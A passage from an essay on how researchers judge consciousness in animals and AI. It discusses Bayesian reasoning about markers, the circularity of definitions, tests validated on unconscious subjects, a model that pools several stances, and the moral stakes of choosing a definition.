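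The Transmitter's *Babies, bees and bots* asks how researchers can know when a feature that indicates consciousness in people also indicates it in something very different. If they need a theory of consciousness to answer this, the marker method becomes theory-heavy after all. Birch's approach partly avoids this by testing in the animal itself whether masking affects the abilities together. But this still requires assuming that a pattern that separates conscious from unconscious perception in people does the same in a bee.

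In *Behaving from Within* (2026), Braem, like Griffin, treats behaviour as a suggestive sign of consciousness, not direct evidence. He thinks research on the human brain can help identify which abilities to look for, but that markers should also show how an animal's own evaluations shape what it does. Learning a new colour rule shows that a bee has an ability. If the bee also gives up a preferred flower when the flower becomes too hot, and returns when it is hungrier, its behaviour reveals something about what matters to it at that moment.

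This would make markers more relevant to feelings, which tests of vision hardly address. But Braem also argues that even very simple organisms take their internal states into account when they act, so this kind of evaluation may be too widespread to show which animals are conscious, as Yerkes found with learning. Masking could help here too. Bumblebees can weigh heat against sugar using colours they have learned to associate with each. An experimenter could show those colours too briefly for the bees to use them in Birch's other tasks, and see whether the bees still make the trade-off. To interpret the result, researchers would first need to know whether people can weigh a reward against a harm without consciously seeing the signals for either.

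## Whether the definition decides the answer: the debate from 2020 to 2026

Experiments could show whether masking removes some of a bee's abilities and spares others, as it does in people, but researchers would still have to argue that this pattern has anything to do with experience. Critics suspect that researchers always base this link on their own definition of consciousness, so that a list of conscious species only repeats what its author meant by "conscious". The critics are sometimes right, and since 2020 philosophers and scientists have tried to work out when, and to find methods that avoid the problem.

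### When a sign is evidence

Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes the charge precise. In terms of odds, it is

odds after finding a marker = odds before × (rate of the marker in conscious species ÷ rate in other species)

For example, if 80 per cent of each group has the marker, the ratio of the two rates is 1 and the marker does not help tell the groups apart, however impressive the behaviour looks.

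If a researcher defines consciousness as having the marker, then 100 per cent of conscious species have it and no other species do. The ratio of these two rates is infinite, so observing the marker once makes it certain that the animal is conscious, whatever anyone thought beforehand. This reasoning is circular because the researcher has not measured either rate, and no experiment could have produced a different ratio.

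A definition can also distort the ratio less obviously, because calculating the two rates requires first sorting species into conscious and not conscious. Suppose three researchers agree that six out of ten species can reverse a learned choice, but disagree about which of the ten are conscious.

| Researcher | Species counted as conscious | Conscious species with the marker | Other species with the marker | Ratio |
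|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | Infinite |
| C | 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 |

A, B and C accept the same observations, but the marker is fair evidence to A, proof to B and useless to C. B could reach this result by sorting the species according to a trait that goes with reversal learning, such as a large brain, without defining consciousness as reversal learning.

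Research on people partly avoids this problem because people can report what they saw. An experimenter can therefore measure how often an ability appears with and without awareness, as in tests of the facilitation hypothesis. But these rates are for conscious and unconscious perception within one species, and applying Bayes's rule across species requires the rates among species that are conscious and species that are not.

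### Signs that are too human, too loose or too strict

The most obvious fault is to define consciousness by its sign. In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues give the example of following commands, which doctors accept as evidence that a brain-injured patient is conscious. Someone could defend this test by defining anything that reliably follows commands as conscious. That definition would justify the test for every patient, but it would also count any computer program that reliably follows commands as conscious.

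Researchers make a different mistake when they choose signs that only human-like animals can show. Branding describes how this could happen under a method that Andrews proposed in 2020. Researchers start with the features that lead people to see one another as having minds, look for other features that go with these, and use both to extend the list of likely conscious animals. If the starting feature is a human-like facial expression, the list begins with only people and other primates. These animals share a prefrontal cortex with other mammals, so the list grows to include all mammals, but it can never include an octopus. Branding compares this to training a computer to recognise flowers using only yellow daffodils, which may leave it unable to identify a purple pansy as a flower.

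A sign of this kind can still be good evidence of consciousness when an animal has it. But treating a low score as a low chance of consciousness is harmful, because it ranks animals by their resemblance to people.

A researcher can also describe a sign so loosely that every species has it, or so strictly that none does. The philosopher Henry Shevlin calls the underlying difficulty the specificity problem. Theories of consciousness describe mechanisms in people but do not specify how much of a mechanism another creature needs to be conscious. Schwitzgebel imagines scientists discovering three features that produce consciousness in people and then finding rough counterparts in a snail. The snail cannot say what it experiences, and the scientists cannot tell from the human research whether the counterparts are close enough to produce consciousness.

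Trade-offs between harm and reward illustrate the problem. Irvine argued in 2020 that the nematode *C. elegans* makes simple trade-offs of this kind (reported in Dung 2022, *Assessing tests of animal consciousness*). If any such trade-off counts, the worm passes, and very few animals are likely to fail. If the animal has to rely on remembered signals, as bumblebees did when they chose between heated feeders, nobody knows whether the worm would pass. Both criteria are reasonable, and the choice between them changes which species pass without any new observation.

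### Unconscious people and nonconscious creatures

Even a marker that works well in people may mislead in other species. Browning and Veit distinguish unconscious processes, which occur in a creature that has other experiences, from nonconscious ones, which occur in a creature that has none. Researchers test most markers by whether they separate conscious from unconscious perception in people, and then use them to separate conscious creatures from nonconscious ones. Browning and Veit call this the problem of indicator validity.

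They compare it to looking for signs of life by studying corpses. Only dead animals decompose, so a careless researcher might take decomposition as the sign that something is not alive. Rocks would then count as living, because they do not decompose.

The mistake can make a marker look better than it is. A young animal might find food by an innate, unconscious process and later come to rely on conscious learning, until the old process no longer works. Tests on adults would show that they need consciousness to find food, although they once managed without it. Similarly, suppose an ability appears in 90 per cent of people who consciously see a stimulus and 10 per cent of those who do not. The ratio between the two groups is 9. But if 90 per cent of conscious species have the ability, and 60 per cent of nonconscious species have evolved another way to do the same thing, the ratio between species,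 which is the one that matters, is only 1.5.

It can also make a marker look worse. People sometimes drive home and remember nothing of the drive, and some people have driven, shopped or cooked after taking certain sleeping drugs. These cases seem to show that complex behaviour can occur without consciousness. Browning and Veit reply that people may be able to do these things unconsciously only because they first learned them consciously. If so, a creature that had never been conscious could not do them.

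Even if a marker is valid in people, researchers still need a reason to apply it to other species. They can appeal to similar bodies and a shared evolutionary history, which give good support for applying a marker to monkeys but less for applying it to insects. Finding the same marker in distantly related species also proves little. Biologists once thought that eyes had evolved separately many times, but later found that the same gene underlies them. Consciousness in vertebrates and insects might likewise have a common source, in which case they would not be two independent cases.

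Browning and Veit recommend combining kinds of evidence that rely on different assumptions, because agreement between markers adds little if they all come from the same comparison in people. Their example combines learning across a time gap, avoidance of harm and suitably complex brain circuits. The advice is sensible, but the example is weaker than it looks. The evidence on learning comes from the human comparison they criticise, and they note elsewhere in the essay that bacteria move away from acid. Dung accepts that the problem is real but thinks that closer and more detailed similarities gradually reduce it, and that an invertebrate needs more striking similarities than a mammal does. When Browning and Veit reissued their essay in October 2026, they still described measurement as one of the field's biggest challenges.

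### The comparison with thermometers

Scientists once had a similar difficulty with temperature. To check that the liquid in a thermometer expands evenly as it warms, they needed to know the true temperature at each step, which they could find only with a thermometer. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress without a settled theory of heat by checking which instruments agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings under the same conditions, while air thermometers agreed much better.

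Bayne and colleagues take the history of the thermometer as a model. People began with sensations of hot and cold, built instruments that roughly matched them, and eventually used the instruments to correct judgments based on sensation. Cool water feels warm to a hand that has been in snow, but people no longer conclude that the water is warm. In the same way, researchers could start from ordinary signs of consciousness, such as speech, and later correct them.

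In *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, Michel shows that even research on people is still at this stage. He examines a scale on which people rate how clearly they saw something, and argues that researchers who don't ask what the ratings measure will interpret them ambiguously. For instance, someone who reports a "brief glimpse" may have had a faint experience or a hunch.

The comparison is encouraging because it shows that theory and measurement can depend on each other without preventing progress. But Regnault could put two thermometers in the same bath, and anyone could check them against boiling water and melting ice. In research on consciousness, the only comparable fixed points are people who can say what they experience.

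### From harder human cases outward

Bayne and colleagues consider three ways to justify a test of consciousness. One is to show that it is a version of a test people already trust. For example, if moving a hand on request is evidence that a patient is conscious, brain activity showing that the patient is imagining a game of tennis on request should be too, because both are ways of following a command. This reasoning is sound, but it does not extend to creatures for which there is no accepted test.

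Researchers can also derive the test from a theory, but scientists take at least 22 theories seriously, and these imply conflicting answers. The approach is also circular, because a theory has to predict correctly who is conscious, and checking those predictions requires a test.

Bayne and colleagues prefer to treat consciousness as a natural kind, a group whose members share an underlying nature rather than just an appearance. Samples of water form a natural kind because they have the same chemical composition. If conscious creatures also share a nature, the familiar signs are symptoms of it, and researchers can revise the list of signs as they learn more.

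Researchers would begin with healthy adults, who can report their experiences, and find several tests that agree. They would then apply these tests to people who are asleep, sedated or brain-injured, or to infants, and add other tests suited to each group. They would become more confident in the tests that agreed and less confident in any test that kept disagreeing with the rest, even when it was used on healthy adults. They would move on to creatures less like the original group only after these steps.

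When two tests disagree about the same patient, we can use their error rates to decide which to believe. Suppose a patient imagines tennis on request but shows no sign of following the story of a film. Suppose also, with invented figures, that 40 per cent of conscious patients and 2 per cent of unconscious ones pass the tennis test, while 50 per cent and 5 per cent pass the film test. Passing the tennis test multiplies the odds of consciousness by 20, and failing the film test multiplies them by 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. Together, the results multiply the odds by about 10.5, which raises an even chance of consciousness to about 91 per cent. The failure has little effect because half of conscious patients also fail the film test.

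For patients, doctors can partly check such figures against who later recovers. Animals offer no comparable outcome because they never become able to speak. It is also unclear when researchers should move on to the octopus. A newborn baby is far closer to a healthy adult human by ancestry, but Bayne and colleagues note that some measures of mental ability might put the adult octopus closer.

The method also favours human-like consciousness, as they admit. If octopuses are conscious because of something quite different, a search that starts from people may miss it. Bayne and colleagues reply that there is no evidence yet for more than one underlying nature, and that measures of the complexity of brain activity have worked well across sleep, anaesthesia and coma. These measures do work in patients, but a method that looks for human-like signs would be unlikely to find evidence of a different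 kind of consciousness, so the lack of such evidence is only weak support for a single nature. Mckilliam, in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, is more pessimistic, arguing that both testing theories and refining measurements step by step face serious challenges.

### Testing the tests

Dung proposes eight standards for judging a test of animal consciousness. Passing a test that meets more of them is stronger evidence.

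| Standard | Example |
|---|---|
| The behaviour resembles that of people and is more than a simple reflex | Limping after an injury |
| Human experiments suggest that the behaviour depends on consciousness | Learning across a time gap |
| Conscious and unconscious perception have opposite effects | Macaques responding to long and short cues |
| The test shows selective attention | Archerfish picking out a moving target |
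| It shows that the animal combines many kinds of information | Acting for the sake of a result |
| It shows that the animal monitors its own mind | Declining a difficult test |
| It varies awareness while keeping the stimulus nearly the same | Masking |
| Several signs appear and disappear together | Abilities that masking removes as a group |

The middle three come from features that many theories of consciousness share, so the standards do not depend on any one theory. Archerfish, for example, found a target that moved differently from the objects around it just as quickly when there were more of those objects. Mammals do the same when a target catches their attention.

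Dung applies the standards to an experiment on goldfish. The fish made fewer attempts to feed where they received shocks, and fewer still when the shocks were stronger, but hungrier fish made more attempts. This behaviour is more than a reflex and seems to require combining different kinds of information. But nobody has shown that people need consciousness to make such trade-offs, and an experimenter has no obvious way to mask hunger or a shock.

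Dung also criticizes the eight criteria for pain that reviewers applied to crabs, octopuses and insects. Having receptors for harm, or responding to painkillers, shows how an animal's nervous system handles injury but not whether the animal feels anything. Three other criteria depend on combining information, so an unconscious animal that could meet one might meet all three. He considers the list suitable for deciding which animals the law should protect but rather weak as scientific evidence.

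Some researchers check a test by trying it on subjects that almost certainly feel nothing. Washburn did this informally with gunpowder and violins. The Tibetan philosopher Gendun Chopel, whom Branding quotes, described a similar argument among Buddhists. When people claimed that trees are sentient because their leaves fold at night, the traditional reply was that leather also moves, shrinking near a fire, though Chopel found the Venus flytrap harder to dismiss.

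In 2022, Georgia Mason and J. M. Lavery made the method systematic. Their test cases were plants and single-celled organisms, spinal cords disconnected from the brain, mammals and birds without the upper parts of their brains, and people who were unconscious or unaware of a stimulus. Between them, these subjects approach and avoid things, cry out, and learn in several ways, including some kinds of learning across a time gap. Mason and Lavery concluded that unlearned responses such as flight and crying out are not good signs of consciousness.

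This is useful because it estimates how often a marker appears without consciousness, which most research on markers does not do. But it works only if the subjects really are unconscious. Irvine assumed that *C. elegans* is not conscious and concluded that trade-offs are a poor sign of consciousness because the worm makes them. Someone less sure about the worm could conclude instead that it might be conscious. Dung allows for this by suggesting that researchers reconsider whether a subject is unconscious if it passes many tests that the other subjects fail.

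One of his own requirements is too strict. He argues that if people ever do something unconsciously, similar behaviour in an animal gives no reason to attribute consciousness to it. But if people did something consciously 95 per cent of the time, the same behaviour in an animal could still make consciousness more likely, though less so than if people always did it consciously.

### Pooling rival definitions

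*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combines many views of consciousness instead of choosing one. Researchers at Rethink Priorities and elsewhere built the model mainly to assess AI systems. It includes 13 "stances", some of which are scientific theories, such as the workspace theory, and others looser views, such as the idea that consciousness is linked to resembling a living organism. The stances weight features such as attention and intelligence differently. The evidence for these features comes from 206 more specific indicators, and experts estimated how likely language models and chickens were to have each one. Shiller and colleagues supplied the answers for people and for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed fixed scripts.

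They started every system at a probability of one in six, applied Bayes's rule under each stance, and averaged the results, giving more weight to stances that 13 experts found more plausible.

| System | Pooled probability | Range across stances | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 85% | 60% to 96% | 28 |
| Chickens | 49% | 20% to 82% | 4.6 |
| Language models of 2024 | 8% | 2% to 57% | 0.43 |
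| ELIZA | 0.6% | 3% at most | 0.05 |

The ratio of the final odds to the starting odds measures the strength of the evidence separately from the starting point. For humans, the odds rose from 1:5 to about 85:15, a ratio of about 28. A ratio below 1 means the evidence counts against consciousness. Shiller and colleagues tentatively endorse the comparisons between systems but warn against taking the probabilities at face value, because these depend heavily on the starting figure.

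The spread of the chickens' scores is more informative than their average. Chickens scored 20 per cent on the higher-order stance, which emphasises awareness of one's own mental states, and 82 per cent on one that emphasises control of a body. The language models did best on the stances concerned with complex thinking and with resemblance to a person, where chickens had some of their lower scores. So the model shows which definitions the answer depends on, and readers who reject a stance can leave it out.

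The model does not show that the definitions are right. Shiller and colleagues decided how strongly each feature counts by reading the literature and consulting experts. "Strong support", for example, starts from the assumption that a feature is eight times as common in conscious systems as in others, before some adjustments. A modeller could normally correct such a figure using data, but Shiller and colleagues point out that they cannot, because nobody can directly observe which systems are conscious. The ratios therefore still come from the definitions, of which there are now 13.

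Other weaknesses are easier to fix. Only two experts answered the questions about chickens, the sole nonhuman animals in the model. The stances do not include unlimited associative learning. The model also treats indicators as independent once the feature behind them is known, although many overlap, so it can count the same evidence twice. Shiller and colleagues use Wittgenstein's example of buying a second copy of a newspaper to check a story in the first.

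The result for humans is a useful check because people know that they are conscious. One version of recurrent processing theory gave them only 60 per cent, so either the theory is wrong or the indicators leave out much of what it requires. The score for chickens is less informative because there is no agreed answer to compare it with.

### Presuming that animals are conscious

Results depend heavily on the starting probability, so some of the debate is about what it should be. Andrews argued that counting markers cannot settle which animals are conscious, and has proposed that researchers assume all animals are conscious and study how their experiences differ.

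Andrews argues in part that reasons for excluding an animal rely on theories that nobody has established. For example, a researcher might exclude animals without a central nervous system on the grounds that consciousness combines signals and spreads them widely. She replies that this assumes both that consciousness does this job and that only a central nervous system can do it.

The evidence on chickens, with a ratio of 4.6, raises a probability of 1 per cent to about 4 per cent, and one of 90 per cent to about 98 per cent. Two people who start from different presumptions could therefore agree on every indicator and still reach opposite conclusions, without either making a mistake in reasoning.

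Presuming consciousness avoids having to choose a marker and could encourage research on animals that scientists have neglected, but it does not show that they are conscious. Andrews also needs a reason to draw the line around the animal kingdom, which includes sponges, though they have no neurons, and excludes the Venus flytrap. She does not treat the presumption as certain, which would make it impossible to revise under Bayes's rule. According to Branding, she thinks that a mature theory could exclude some animals, but she does not expect such a theory soon.

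Andrews, Birch and Sebo helped to organise the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness in April 2024. It is more cautious than the Cambridge Declaration of 2012, which attributed the basis of consciousness to octopuses outright. The New York signatories found strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. They held that it is irresponsible to ignore this possibility in decisions that affect an animal.

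The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau objected that sophisticated behaviour is not by itself evidence of consciousness, because people can also respond to things they do not consciously perceive. Researchers would have to separate conscious from unconscious perception in the animal. This is a good objection to treating clever behaviour in insects as strong evidence, but it counts less against the claim that insects might be conscious, since the experiments Lau wants could turn out either way. The weaker part of the declaration is the phrase "realistic possibility", which has no agreed threshold, so one reader might take it to mean 1 per cent and another 20 per cent.

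### Whether any animal can fail

If no result could show that an animal probably lacks consciousness, research could only add to the list of conscious species. Branding argues that whether markers can exclude an animal from it depends on how researchers chose them.

Some researchers take their markers from a theory of human consciousness. To conclude that an animal is not conscious, they would need a broader theory that covers other species, and they could build one only if they already knew which species are conscious. Other researchers rely on similarity to humans, and they cannot know whether their markers apply to all conscious animals or only to human-like ones.

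Researchers who rely on the function of consciousness seem better placed to rule it out in an animal, because they can observe that the animal does not perform that function. But the function may also vary across species. Someone who studied keratin only in reptiles would conclude that it is for scales and claws, and would miss fur and hooves. Branding concludes that none of these approaches can currently rule out consciousness in any animal.

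Tye's exception, for animals that give some reason to doubt the inference from behaviour, might exclude them. If a man behaved normally all his life and a doctor then discovered that he had no brain, people might doubt that he had been conscious. Tye thinks that the tiny nervous system of *C. elegans* raises a similar doubt. But Birch's objection, that deciding what counts as such a reason requires a theory, applies here too.

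Feinberg and Mallatt concluded that roundworms and flatworms are not conscious, partly because these worms did not seem to make trade-offs. But Irvine later argued that *C. elegans*, a roundworm, makes simple trade-offs. The exclusion had depended on how much research had been done and on what counted as a trade-off.

Still, Branding's conclusion is too strong if it means that missing markers can never count against consciousness. He criticises Andrews for comparing markers to a Covid test, since a negative Covid test does make infection less likely. If one missing marker multiplies the odds of consciousness by 0.72, five independent ones multiply them by about 0.2, which lowers the probability that an animal is conscious from 50 per cent to about 16 per cent. But the five may not be independent. An octopus could lack all of them simply because people chose them with mammals in mind.

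Sceptics doubt that markers can count in favour of consciousness either. Michel made a detailed sceptical argument in 2019. According to Browning and Veit, he held that neuroscientific evidence cannot settle whether fish feel pain, and that people should therefore remain agnostic. In 2026, comparative psychologists, including Edward Wasserman, were still raising doubts about the study of animal consciousness.

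A sceptic can accept all the experiments and deny only that anyone knows the ratio in Bayes's rule. This is a fair reply to anyone who gives an exact probability that a fish feels pain. But people who hold that behaviour and brains provide no evidence about animal experience are themselves claiming to know the ratio, which they take to be 1, and they have no more direct evidence for that value than their opponents have for another. They would also need to explain why the same kinds of evidence are good enough for a human infant.

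### If there is no fact to find

In his 2019 book *Human and Animal Minds*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts the workspace theory for people but argues that for many animals, the question of whether they are conscious has no correct answer. In his view, people pick out their own experiences by attending to them from the inside, and this does not identify any property beyond what the brain does. Other animals have something like the human workspace, but in different forms and to different degrees. Scientists could learn everything about how a crow's brain shares information and still ask whether the crow is conscious, though there may be nothing more for them to discover.

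He means that the question may have no definite answer, not that the answer is hidden. Even counting every hair on a man with thinning hair may not settle whether he is bald. If consciousness in crows is like this, a definition that includes them and one that excludes them could both fit all the facts. Choosing between the definitions would be a decision about how to use a word, and the charge that definitions decide the answer would be correct, because nothing else could.

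Carruthers's conclusion depends on his theory. People who think a creature either has experience or lacks it will say that the crow either feels something or does not, even if scientists cannot find out which. Someone could also accept that consciousness has vague boundaries but think that monkeys, or even crows, fall well inside them. Shiller and colleagues treat consciousness as either present or absent, but suggest that readers who disagree could interpret a score as how determinate it is that a system is conscious.

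### What moral stakes do to definitions

Carruthers thinks that little of moral importance depends on the answer, but many people disagree, which makes the choice of definition matter more. Bayne and colleagues describe several views about why consciousness matters. The most common is that a creature deserves moral concern only if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. A minority thinks that any experience is enough. Others give more weight to more complex experiences or to self-awareness. People with different moral views will therefore want researchers to look for different things. A test that showed only that a creature sees colours would settle the matter for the minority, but Browning and Veit would still want to know whether anything feels good or bad to it.

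The stakes also affect which mistakes people will accept. Bayne and colleagues expect that some groups, such as animal rights advocates, will prefer a test that misses few conscious creatures, even if it wrongly includes some that aren't conscious. People who would have to change how they farm or fish have a reason to prefer a test that wrongly includes few creatures, even if it misses some conscious ones. Either side can get the result it wants by describing a marker more loosely or more strictly.

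People who favour protecting an animal do not need to change the definition of consciousness, because they can argue openly about how much risk to accept. Suppose protecting an animal costs 1 unit, and failing to protect a conscious one does 20 units of harm. Protection is then worthwhile once the probability of consciousness exceeds 5 per cent, even if the animal is probably not conscious. Someone who gives the harm more weight can lower this threshold without reinterpreting the evidence.

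The starting probability can still change the decision. With the ratio of 4.6 for chickens, a person who started at 1 per cent would end at about 4 per cent and not protect them, while one who started at 2 per cent would end at about 9 per cent and protect them.
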